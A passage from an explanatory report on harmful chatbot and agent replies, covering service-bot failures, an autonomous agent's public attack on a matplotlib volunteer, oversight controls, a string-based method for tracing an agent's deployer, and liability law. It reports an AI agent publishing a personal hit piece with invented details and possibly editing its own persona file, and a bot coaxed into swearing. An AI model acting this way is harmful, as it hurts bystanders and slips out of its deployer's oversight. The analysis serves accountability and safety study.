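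Age ratings cover more of what parents worry about. The ESRB rates games in North America, and PEGI rates them in much of Europe. Both belong to the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which issues ratings for digital games based on a questionnaire that the developer fills in. The ESRB rates Fortnite Teen, for players aged 13 and over, and PEGI gives it an exclamation mark, which means that parental guidance is advised.

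Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) require every creator to get an IARC rating and to disclose violence, sexuality, crude humour and strong language accurately. The rules allow infrequent mild profanity but ban sexual expletives and hateful language. A character's persona must suit its island's rating. Epic wrote these rules for creators rather than for its own Vader, but both the f-word and the slur would violate them.

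The rating questionnaire works well for a pirate with scripted lines, but when a model generates the lines, the developer can only report what happened in testing. A test that finds no swearing can't rule out rare cases, and a popular island might produce a million lines in a weekend. The rating therefore shows parents what the developer intended, but doesn't guarantee every reply. Whether a character talks only about the game can also matter legally, because California's law on companion chatbots exempts some video game characters that do.

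Parents can use Epic Games' account settings to decide whether a child can talk to AI characters in Fortnite at all. Epic Games' *Can I report something an LLM-powered character says in Fortnite?* explains that players who hear something toxic can report it under a separate category in the report menu, "Conversational AI". Reporting a human player's voice is a different process, so a family should choose the right one and save a recording first.

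### Evidence of harm to players

Most public evidence about live-generated game characters consists of clips, rules and company statements. It shows that these characters can produce toxic replies, but includes very little about how players feel afterwards.

Research on human players offers an indirect comparison. NYU Stern's *Hearing The Problem* (2025) reports that after Activision introduced Modulate's ToxMod in 2023, the number of players exposed to severe toxic voice chat fell by about 50% between late August and October, and retention in the moderated lobbies rose by 28%. This suggests that abuse drives some players away. But the figures come from Activision and Modulate, and players can stop playing for many reasons besides being hurt.

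It is also unclear how well the comparison applies to bots. People felt less ashamed when software criticised their work than when a manager did, so a bot's insult may hurt less than a human rival's. But if a bot had learned its taunts from real players and spoke them in a convincing human voice, they might hurt just as much.

With the consent of adult players, a studio could randomly assign some of them a villain that taunts only their character and others a villain that also mocks their playing, then ask about their mood right after the match and again the next day. The statistics that Epic Games introduced for creators in July 2026 can't show how a character affects players' mood because they count how many players talk to it and how often. A ten-minute argument with an abusive character would therefore look like a success.

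## Checking an automated agent

It is harder for a customer to leave a conversation with a company's service bot than for a player to quit a match with a game character they dislike. The customer usually has a problem to solve, such as a missing parcel, and the company decides whether they can reach anyone else. Other agents post and write code on the open internet, where they may attack someone who never spoke to them. A reviewer should therefore check what an agent was able to do and who could have stopped it, as well as what it said.

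### The parcel bot that swore

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked delivery firm DPD's chatbot about a missing parcel. The bot had no information about it. In IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*, he complained that it also couldn't transfer him to a person or give him the call centre's number.

Beauchamp then asked DPD's chatbot for a joke and began to experiment. According to Fortune (2024), the bot wrote a poem about how terrible DPD was, called itself "useless" and described DPD as "the worst delivery firm in the world". Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer* reports that the bot swore only because Beauchamp told it to. DPD blamed an error after a system update and disabled the chatbot.

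The DPD case is a poor example of a toxic reply, because Beauchamp had asked for the swearing and posted it with a laughing emoji, and the insults were about the bot and the company. The worse failure came earlier, when a customer with an ordinary problem could not get past the bot. A profanity filter would not have fixed that, though it would have spared DPD the embarrassment. TechInformed reports that Beauchamp's post had more than 25,000 likes while he was still without his parcel.

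### Diet tips from an eating-disorder charity

In 2023, the chatbot Tessa gave polite but dangerous advice. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, was closing its helpline and promoting Tessa as "a meaningful prevention resource", according to Michigan Public (2023). Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot. Global News' *Eating disorder AI chatbot disabled after giving out weight-loss advice* reports that Tessa recommended she count calories and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000.

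This advice is toxic when it comes from an eating-disorder charity because it encourages people to do something that could make them seriously ill. A diet app might give the same advice to a healthy adult without anyone objecting.

Tessa also failed to respond to "I hate my body" when Gizmodo reporters tested it. Researchers had designed the bot to help prevent eating disorders, and Michigan Public attributes the weight-loss advice to AI features added later. Any safety testing of the original bot would be weak evidence that the version Maxwell used was safe.

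*National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA took its chatbot Tessa offline less than a week after announcing that it would replace the helpline staff. Former staff claimed that NEDA had fired them for trying to unionise. Whatever its reason, NEDA was removing the people who could have helped a caller when the bot failed.

### Service bots since 2025

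More recent cases have been odd rather than abusive. *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’* (Hogg, 2025) describes a bank's bot that objected to part of the bank's own name. The rebuke was unfair but hardly toxic. In 2026 the assistant of the Australian supermarket Woolworths rambled about its mother. The University of Sydney (2026) compares this with the DPD case and with Air Canada's chatbot, whose invented refund rule led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

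These cases suggest that service bots fail customers more often by being useless or wrong than by insulting them. But there are only a handful of cases, and reporters may prefer funny stories.

Testers should give a service bot a problem it can't solve, because many real customers will have one. They should ask for a person in several ways, become gradually more annoyed, and record how many messages it takes to reach somebody. They should also mention something serious, such as a missing parcel that contains medicine. The bot fails if it never connects the customer to a person, even if it stays polite.

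### The agent that attacked a volunteer

OpenClaw is free software that lets people run an agent on their own computer. It connects a language model of the user's choice to memory, tools and messaging services. By default, it also prompts the model every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). On every turn, the software gives the model several text files that set out the agent's persona and instructions. The agent can edit these files itself.

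In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs that has about 130 million downloads a month. In the agent's test, the change cut the time for one operation by 36%. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, declined it because the task was for human contributors. He had written up the task to give beginners practice, which took longer than making the change himself. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to justify the change anyway.

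The agent then searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a log the agent published on its blog, records that it next wrote a "scathing blog post", put it online and linked to it from the page where Shambaugh had declined the code. According to the log, all this happened within two hours of the agent submitting the code.

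The post, *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, was about 1,100 words long. It claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by an AI and wanted to protect "his little fiefdom", and added, "It's insecurity, plain and simple." In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the post also presented made-up details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet.

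Part of the post was a legitimate complaint, which cited a 25% speed-up that matplotlib had accepted from Shambaugh and called for code to be judged on its merits. But the claims about his character were guesses, and they demeaned him by name in front of his colleagues. That makes the post toxic, even though a human programmer might have written something similar in anger.

The agent later apologised on matplotlib's page and on its blog, but its post attacking Shambaugh stayed online. Taking it down would have helped him more. Meanwhile, the agent kept offering code to other projects, including the mathematics library SymPy, where contributors recognised the account and warned one another.

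### What the deployer had told the agent

About a week after the attack, the agent's deployer contacted Shambaugh anonymously. They described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, check for replies on a schedule, and blog frequently so that they could follow its work. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before the agent posted it.

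The deployer also shared the agent's persona file, which Shambaugh published. It included the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't be an asshole", along with instructions to have strong opinions, push back against people who tried to bully the agent, and support free speech. Shambaugh calls the file remarkably tame because it contained none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safeguards. The deployer did not know when two of the more combative lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added, so the agent may have added them itself.

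Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction at 75%. He gives 20% to the deployer having ordered or approved it, and 5% to a human having posed as an agent. These are one well-informed person's estimates, and the evidence behind them is mixed:

- The account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. This suggests that software was running the account, but the deployer could have sent it a message at any time.
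- The long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. A person could still have asked for them.
- The deployer's account fits the agent's public activity, but they are anonymous, have a reason to play down their part, and may have made up the persona file.

Some reporters were more sceptical. Gizmodo's *It’s Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* argues that stories about the case were too credulous, and 404 Media points out that people had been posing as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

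The laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. Over two weeks, their OpenClaw agents rarely set themselves tasks and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. Scheduled tasks also often failed to run. But MJ Rathbun's deployer had explicitly told it to schedule its own work. When it reported comments on its code, the deployer usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

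A reviewer can criticise the deployer without settling who thought of the attack. By their own account, the deployer gave the agent a combative persona and a public blog, then discouraged it from checking with them. After the attack they told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

### When an agent can publish

An insult in a private chat reaches one user, who can close the window. Shambaugh was a bystander who had only done a routine piece of volunteer work. He couldn't close a chat window, change the agent's settings or switch it off.

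A day later, the post was on the first page of Google results for Shambaugh's name, he told WTOP (2026). He worried that an employer might ask ChatGPT about him and get the agent's version. There is no report of this happening, but Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its blog without his account or the original discussion. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story but had to withdraw its article, which contained quotes that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him.

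Shambaugh laughed at the attack, but he was unusually well prepared for it. He knew at once that the author was an agent, and he had the time and skill to publish a reply that day. Someone who thought an obsessive stranger had written the post might have feared for their safety. So when an agent attacks a bystander, a reviewer should record where the post appeared, who repeated it and how long it stayed up, as well as how the person felt.

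The rules of the project where a dispute began may not cover an attack published elsewhere. Matplotlib bans agents from taking part in the project, which let Shambaugh decline the code, but the attack appeared on the agent's own site. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compared the AI policies of six open-source organisations. Only two addressed agents that act alone, and none covered an agent that attacks a named person after a rejection.

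For about a week, the agent was the only visible party. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) checked OpenClaw against a list of 20 conditions that prevent accountability and found 17 of them. They argue that in such a case no effort can make anyone answerable unless the arrangement itself changes. The deployer's message doesn't refute this, because it was voluntary and anonymous. But some of the changes needed are quite ordinary, such as registering who runs an agent.

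Nobody knows how common these attacks are. Manita and Amari warn that most of the direct evidence on agents acting alone in open source comes from this one account. Matias (2026) was still asking online in November whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by agents.

### Controls and what they cost

The same six controls would have had very different effects on DPD's bot, Tessa and the matplotlib agent.

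| Control | DPD's bot | Tessa | The matplotlib agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | No poem or swearing, but still no parcel | No weight-loss advice | Code, but no public posts about people |
| Handover to a person | Staff could have looked for the parcel | A helpline worker could have talked to Maxwell | The deployer could have answered Shambaugh |
| Approval before publishing | Too slow for live chat | Experts could have approved a fixed set of answers | The deployer would have had a chance to stop the attack |
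| Identifiable deployer | Already known | Already known | Shambaugh could have asked for the post's removal at once |
| Logs | Would show what the update changed | Would show which version gave the advice | Would show whether the deployer ordered the attack |
| A way to complain | Beauchamp could have reported the dead end directly | Maxwell could have alerted NEDA directly | A contact address could have reached the deployer |

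A narrow scope makes an agent less useful, but the agent in the matplotlib case needed only permission to submit code, not a public blog. The deployer wanted the blog only to keep up with the agent's work, and a private page would have been enough for that. Shambaugh quotes a security writer who argues that OpenClaw is "only useful when it's dangerous", because removing its abilities just produces a more complicated ChatGPT, but this is too pessimistic for the matplotlib case.

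The limit has to be in the software or the account's permissions. A line in the persona file is much weaker, because the model may ignore or edit it. This agent's file already told it not to be an asshole. A service bot's limits can also be too strict, as they were for Virgin Money's customer. Before launch, testers should try messages containing the company's own product names and ordinary complaints.

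Handing customers over to a person costs wages. Suppose a bot has 10,000 conversations a week, 5% of the customers need a person, and each of those customers takes ten minutes. That is about 83 hours of work, or roughly two full-time employees. A company might save this money by hiding its phone number, especially as some chatbot laws exempt customer service, but this would hurt the customers with the hardest problems. To offer handover, NEDA would have had to keep some of the staff Tessa was meant to replace.

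Approval takes time too. If an agent writes 100 messages a day and each takes two minutes to check, its deployer will spend more than three hours a day checking them. Most people would soon start approving messages unread, and someone who tells an agent not to ask would probably approve them unread from the start. Requiring approval only for posts that name or clearly describe a person is more realistic. The matplotlib agent could then have kept sending routine code, while its attack would have been held as a draft.

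Making deployers identifiable reduces their privacy. Many people contribute to open-source software under a pseudonym, and a deployer whose agent has caused outrage may face abuse. A platform could instead keep the deployer's name private, pass on complaints, and disclose the name only when the law requires it.

It may also be possible to trace an agent through the company hosting its model. The victim can see what the agent does, and the company can see which account is paying. To connect the two, *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team, put a distinctive string, for example "RMA-7T4Q19", into something the agent will read. The company then searches its logs from those few minutes for the string. This worked almost perfectly when the deployer wasn't trying to hide. For deployers who rewrite incoming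 text, the method uses details that the agent needs for its task, so that removing them makes it work worse.

In the matplotlib case, GitHub could have put such a string in a reply to the agent. It would then have had to ask several model providers which account received the string, because the deployer switched between their models. The method does not work if the model runs on the deployer's own computer. Otherwise, it identifies only an account, which may not be in the deployer's real name.

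Logs can reveal a lot about users. For example, conversations with Tessa could show that somebody had an eating disorder, so a charity should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. For an agent that takes actions, the log should include the deployer's messages and every change to the persona file. Matplotlib's public page shows only what the agent posted there, so Shambaugh could only estimate odds.

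A complaint route needs staff who can act on complaints, and some of those staff will have to handle false or malicious reports. It also has to be open to bystanders, who have no order number or account with the deployer. Beauchamp and Maxwell both complained publicly on social media, which works poorly for people with few followers. When a complaint is about a published attack, the platform should save a copy before hiding the post. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account because it was part of the evidence.

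## Working out who is liable for the harm

A person can have a good complaint about a toxic reply and still have no legal claim. Courts compensate only some kinds of harm, and many toxic replies cause only brief distress that doesn't qualify. Moral responsibility is still a sensible place to start, because judges ask several of the same questions when deciding liability.

### Foresight, control and profit

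A company can foresee a toxic reply without being able to predict the words. Suppose a chatbot gives a seriously abusive reply in one conversation out of 100,000 and holds a million conversations a month. Nobody can tell which conversation will go wrong, but the chance of at least one such reply in a month is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

Writing about the teddy bear Kumma, the law firm FKKS describes drift into harmful content as "a known system characteristic" of generative AI and doubts that "we didn't expect it to say that" will work as a defence. A shop that sold the bear before anyone had tested it had much less reason than the manufacturer to expect harmful content.

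Blame also depends on who could have prevented the reply. Often both the model developer and the deployer could have, and then one's failure doesn't excuse the other. A developer can even cut off a deployer's access to its models, as OpenAI did with Kumma's maker. A parent can unplug the speaker, but usually only after the child has heard the reply.

Profit is a better reason for making a company pay for harm than for blaming it. If a chatbot has a million users and causes $200,000 worth of injuries a month, spreading the cost over all of them comes to 20 cents each a month, while one injured family might face the whole sum alone. As for blame, the charity behind the chatbot Tessa was not trying to make money from it, yet knew better than most companies how dangerous diet tips could be to its users. The owner of the matplotlib agent apparently earned nothing from the attack on Scott Shambaugh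 either.

A user who provokes a chatbot shares the blame for the kind of reply they were trying to get. But a user who asks for a rude joke isn't to blame if the chatbot encourages them to self-harm. It would also be wrong to treat a person in crisis as a provocateur because they kept asking after the chatbot refused.

### The argument that nobody is fully responsible

Some philosophers argue that learning systems create a "responsibility gap", in which each person's share of the blame seems too small for the harm. They hold that people deserve blame only for what they knew about and could control. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model that no engineer chooses individually, so the developer never chose the toxic reply. The deployer only wrote a prompt, and the user only asked a question. The chatbot can't take the blame because it has no money to pay with and nobody can meaningfully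 punish it.

One reply is that people do control the decisions that matter. A company decides whether to test the model, who may use it and when to withdraw it. If it puts an untested chatbot in a toy for three-year-olds, it deserves blame for that decision, whatever the toy says. Someone can also create the gap by choosing to give up control. The matplotlib agent's owner stayed anonymous and discouraged the agent from checking with them, so they can't fairly use their lack of control as an excuse.

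A gap in responsibility can remain even when a company tests thoroughly and installs a good filter, because it may still miss a toxic reply that no expert would have expected. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in that case, but somebody still has to bear the cost, and the law can make the company pay without finding it at fault.

Another suggestion is to make the AI itself legally liable. In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms run autonomously, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). If a chatbot became a legal person without assets or insurance, people it harmed could win in court but collect no damages.

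According to Techdirt's *negligence* page, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that when an agent gets into a computer system, a person does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law, not the agent. Techdirt points out that it can still be hard to work out which person, and the ruling concerns hacking rather than insults.

### What a claimant has to prove

Once someone has identified a company or person to sue, they need a legal claim that fits the harm. The details vary between countries and between US states, but these are the usual requirements in common-law systems:

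| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Where a toxic reply tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, carelessness, and damage that it caused | Ordinary upset usually doesn't count as damage |
| Product liability | A defective product that caused the harm | The court may see the words as ideas, not as a product |
| Negligent misrepresentation | A duty of care, a careless and misleading statement, reasonable reliance on it, and a loss | Nobody relies on an insult |
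| Defamation | A false factual statement about the claimant that reached other people and hurt their reputation | The insult was private, or only an opinion |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Extreme and outrageous conduct, intentional or reckless, that caused severe distress | Words alone are rarely outrageous enough |
| Consumer protection | A deceptive or unfair practice that caused a loss | The customer lost no money |

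Statutes on chatbots create further duties, but these older claims apply even where no such statute exists.

### The airline that blamed its chatbot

The best-known decision on a service bot concerns a reply that was polite but wrong. After their grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The bot replied that Moffatt could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt flew, applied within a week of the first booking, and sent the airline a screenshot of the reply. An employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada refused the refund.

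Moffatt took Air Canada to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Christopher Rivers (2024) wrote that the airline was in effect treating the bot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the bot was just part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

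Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 (Canadian) for two flights. The bereavement fare would have been $979.48, so Rivers awarded the difference, $650.88, plus interest and fees.

The decision has limited authority. In a message to fellow specialists, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) described it as low-level and its analysis as rather superficial. Air Canada also argued badly, giving no information about how its chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it didn't show the tribunal. A better-prepared company might make a stronger contract argument, but it would still struggle to explain why it shouldn't be responsible for its own website.

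*Moffatt* helps people who lose money by believing a bot, but it does little for someone a bot has insulted, because an insult gives the customer nothing to rely on.

### A death and the design of an app

The most detailed ruling on a death linked to a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. For months he had talked with characters on the app Character.AI, mostly ones based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual.

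In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway decided which of the plaintiff's claims could go ahead. A judge at this stage assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so Conway did not find that the app had caused Sewell's death.

**Duty.** The companies argued that they owed Sewell no duty of care. Under Florida law, a hospital may have a duty to prevent a patient's suicide because it has custody of the patient, but Garcia accepted that Character Technologies never had physical custody of her son. Conway instead found a duty because the defendants, by releasing the app, had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. Garcia's complaint alleged in many places that they knew of the danger, and that Google's own employees had warned that users might read too much into a chatbot's words. A small game studio could say that it knew less, but that becomes harder to believe with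 every published case of a chatbot going wrong.

**Product or ideas.** US courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. In an earlier case, the court rejected a mother's product claim over a video game that she said had inspired a player to stab her son, because the harm came from the game's ideas. Conway therefore separated the characters' words from the app's design. She let the product claims proceed where they concerned design, such as the lack of age checks, the lack of tools for reporting problems or excluding indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms, like saying "Uhm".

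Under this approach, a toxic reply is evidence of a defect, not the defect. A parent would do better to argue that a smart speaker's child filter didn't work than that the speaker called their child useless. But this distinction is weak because a filter exists to block words, so the company will answer that a complaint about the filter is really a complaint about words.

Google didn't run Character.AI, but Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology and specialised computing services. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in building it into a product and that makes the product defective. Judge Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough for this claim to proceed, though it would not have been enough to allege only that the app used technology similar to what Google had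 made public. She also let Garcia argue that Google knowingly helped Character Technologies, because Google's services were not routine ones open to everybody.

A developer that rents the same model to thousands of studios on standard terms is in a better position than Google was, because it probably took no substantial part in designing any one game. But if the model insults children regardless of the system prompt, the model itself may be a defective component.

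**Warnings.** Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway allowed this claim too. In Florida, such a claim fails if the person already knew the risk or didn't read the warning that came with the product. Parents who keep using a toy after reading about its explicit replies would therefore weaken their case.

**Distress.** Conway dismissed only one of Garcia's own claims, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact, which a chatbot on a phone can't make, and they have held that even obscene and sexually explicit comments are not enough. The conduct also has to target the claimant, or a close relative while the claimant is present, and Garcia knew nothing of the conversations at the time. A parent who hears a smart speaker abuse their child would meet the presence requirement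 but probably not the contact requirement.

The parties settled, so no jury decided what had caused Sewell's death and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope", or that such lawsuits may destroy the AI industry. Neither outcome seems inevitable. Companies could also keep settling the worst cases for years, leaving the law unclear for everyone else.

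### Carelessness, causation and other people's crimes

A duty of care only obliges a company to be reasonably careful. US lawyers sometimes express this as the Hand formula, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a toy maker could add a filter for $40,000 a year. If there is a 2% chance each year of an injury worth $5 million and the filter would prevent it, the expected loss is $100,000 and the company should buy the filter. If the only likely harm is upset that courts don't compensate, L is close to zero. The formula then gives the company no legal reason to spend anything, even if decency does.

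The claimant must also show that the carelessness probably caused the harm. This is very hard to show for suicide, since nobody knows how much chatbots raise or lower the risk. It is harder still if the user hurts somebody else. A woman has sued OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. That answer will be much more convincing if the conversations looked innocent than if the gunman discussed an attack in them.

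Another lawsuit could test claims for psychological injury, because the user survived. A California man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. He can describe how the replies affected him, and doctors can compare his condition before and after them. OpenAI can point out that he was already ill, which makes it harder to show how much the chatbot worsened his condition.

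### False accusations

Defamation law protects a person's reputation rather than their feelings, so it is better suited to agents that publish statements than to smart speakers that insult people at home. The leading case of 2026 is about Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. On 24 July, Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss his suit.

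Claims Journal quotes Adams as saying that the case opens "a new frontier for defamation law", but she applied ordinary defamation rules at this stage and left the new questions for later. One is Starbuck's claim that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, which he says he learned from the chatbot. Before seeing any evidence, Adams would not rule out that the chatbot could examine its own programming. She was right to leave that open, but Alexa's answers to the mother in Texas showed that a chatbot's account of itself is poor proof, and Google's training records would be far better.

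Starbuck's complaint is about factual claims that someone could check, but most toxic replies contain none. In the matplotlib agent's post, the statement that Shambaugh was insecure is probably an opinion. The made-up details presented as fact would give him a stronger case, but he would first have to find out who owns the agent.

### Broken promises to customers

Consumer protection law lets a claimant rely on what the company promised instead of what the chatbot said. The Florida district court allowed Garcia's claim that the app deceived users to proceed, because many characters insisted that they were real people and the complaint alleged that Sewell had believed it. Some characters also posed as licensed therapists, but Garcia had not specifically alleged that Sewell believed they were licensed, and Judge Conway based this part of her decision on the characters' human-like design.

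FKKS expects regulators to compare advertising with what the model does, so a toy maker that promises "safe" conversation risks regulatory action if the toy's replies are unsafe. Families who sue over that promise may recover little. They usually have to show an actual loss, and if the replies only shocked them, that loss may be no more than what they paid for the toy.

### Free speech as a defence

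In the United States, a company may argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies as speech. Character Technologies made this argument on behalf of its users, saying they had a right to receive the replies. Judge Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, much as an earlier court had let a beer seller defend the rights of its young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the replies were speech.

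The defendants compared the app's characters to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway said they did not explain how the two were alike. The Supreme Court protected games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. Conway also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to a language model.

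Critics think Conway got this wrong. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a US think tank, calls her answer unfortunate, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* adds that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, even where a child had died. This is a serious objection, since a parent who sued over a violent film or song would probably lose.

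However, somebody wrote the film and the song. The dispute is mainly about whether words count as speech if no person means them. Those who think they do can point out that the First Amendment also protects listeners, who may get ideas from a text whoever or whatever produced it. Those who think they don't can answer that a company shouldn't be able to deny choosing the words when someone sues over them and then defend them as its own expression.

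The free-speech defence should work better for game characters than for a parcel firm's bot that insults a customer by accident. A studio that writes a villain's history, aims and sample lines has expressed something, even if the model finishes the sentences. But speech can still lead to liability, as it does in defamation cases. In one of the Florida State University suits, a widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

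### Section 230, terms of use and misuse

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else has posted. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California held that the law barred customers' claims over cryptocurrency scam apps that other people had made and Google had carried in its Play Store, but let the customers amend their complaint. When a company's own model composes an insult, it is much harder to argue that the words came from somebody else. The Section 230 defence is more plausible if a chatbot repeats a post word for word, as an Alexa Prize bot apparently did with one from Reddit, although even then the software selected the post and read it out to that customer.

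Terms of use often limit how much a company will pay, and they may bind adults who accept them. Children can often cancel contracts they have made, and Garcia rejected any that her son had accepted. A guest, a sibling or a stranger whom an agent attacks online has not agreed to the terms.

Misuse is a good defence when the company could not reasonably have expected it. The defence is weaker when a player swears at a game villain, which studios already plan for, and weaker still when a small child asks a toy a strange question.

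### The EU's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, people in the European Union should have a more direct route to compensation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), 2024/2853, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness. It treats AI developers as manufacturers and software as a product, whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. A voice assistant that controls a device can count as a component of that device.

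The harm it covers is narrower. People can claim for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of private data. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which the lawmakers explain as certified damage that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. A diagnosed anxiety disorder could qualify, but feeling miserable for an evening could not. If there is such an injury, national law determines whether the person also gets money for pain and suffering.

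The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an automated agent under its own brand is therefore liable for injuries even if it wasn't at fault, but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves such losses with the customer. Moffatt's claim for an airfare would also fall outside the directive, though national contract or consumer law might cover it.

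A product such as a chatbot is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the intended users and how people, including children, can be expected to use it. A warning on the box doesn't make an unsafe toy safe. To address the responsibility gap, lawmakers also keep a manufacturer liable when it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

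In the directive's preamble, the European Parliament and Council wrote, "Information is not, however, to be considered a product," and gave media files and e-books as examples. A company may argue that a toxic reply is only information. The injured person can answer that the defective product is the chatbot that generated it. The injured person's reading fits the rules on unexpected behaviour better, but courts have not yet chosen between the two.

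The maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component can each be liable for the full damages. A component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. If a game studio writes a persona that makes a safe model humiliate players, the model developer could use this defence, but the studio could not. A shop is normally liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be found and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

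The directive doesn't cover free, open-source software that people supply outside a business. This exception could protect OpenClaw's volunteers, but it wouldn't protect a company that builds the software into a product it sells.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the person need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

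A company's liability isn't reduced because a third party contributed to the harm, but it may be reduced if the injured person was at fault. If a player coaxes abuse out of a game character and a teammate suffers a recognised injury, the player's conduct would not reduce what the company owes the teammate, though it could reduce what the company owes the player for any injury of their own. No contract can exclude or limit liability to the injured person.

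The new directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction moved by one day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under rules from 1985, but a software update that substantially changes a product can make it count as new. A speaker from 2016 that gets a generative chatbot in 2027 might therefore come under the new directive, if the update adds a new danger and changes what the speaker does in a way its maker had not foreseen. A speaker that got its chatbot in July 2026 would probably stay under the 1985 rules.

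The directive takes effect through national laws, and many governments have been slow. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Another 12 had drafts, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Seven, among them France and Ireland, had taken only first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Some will have caught up since. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

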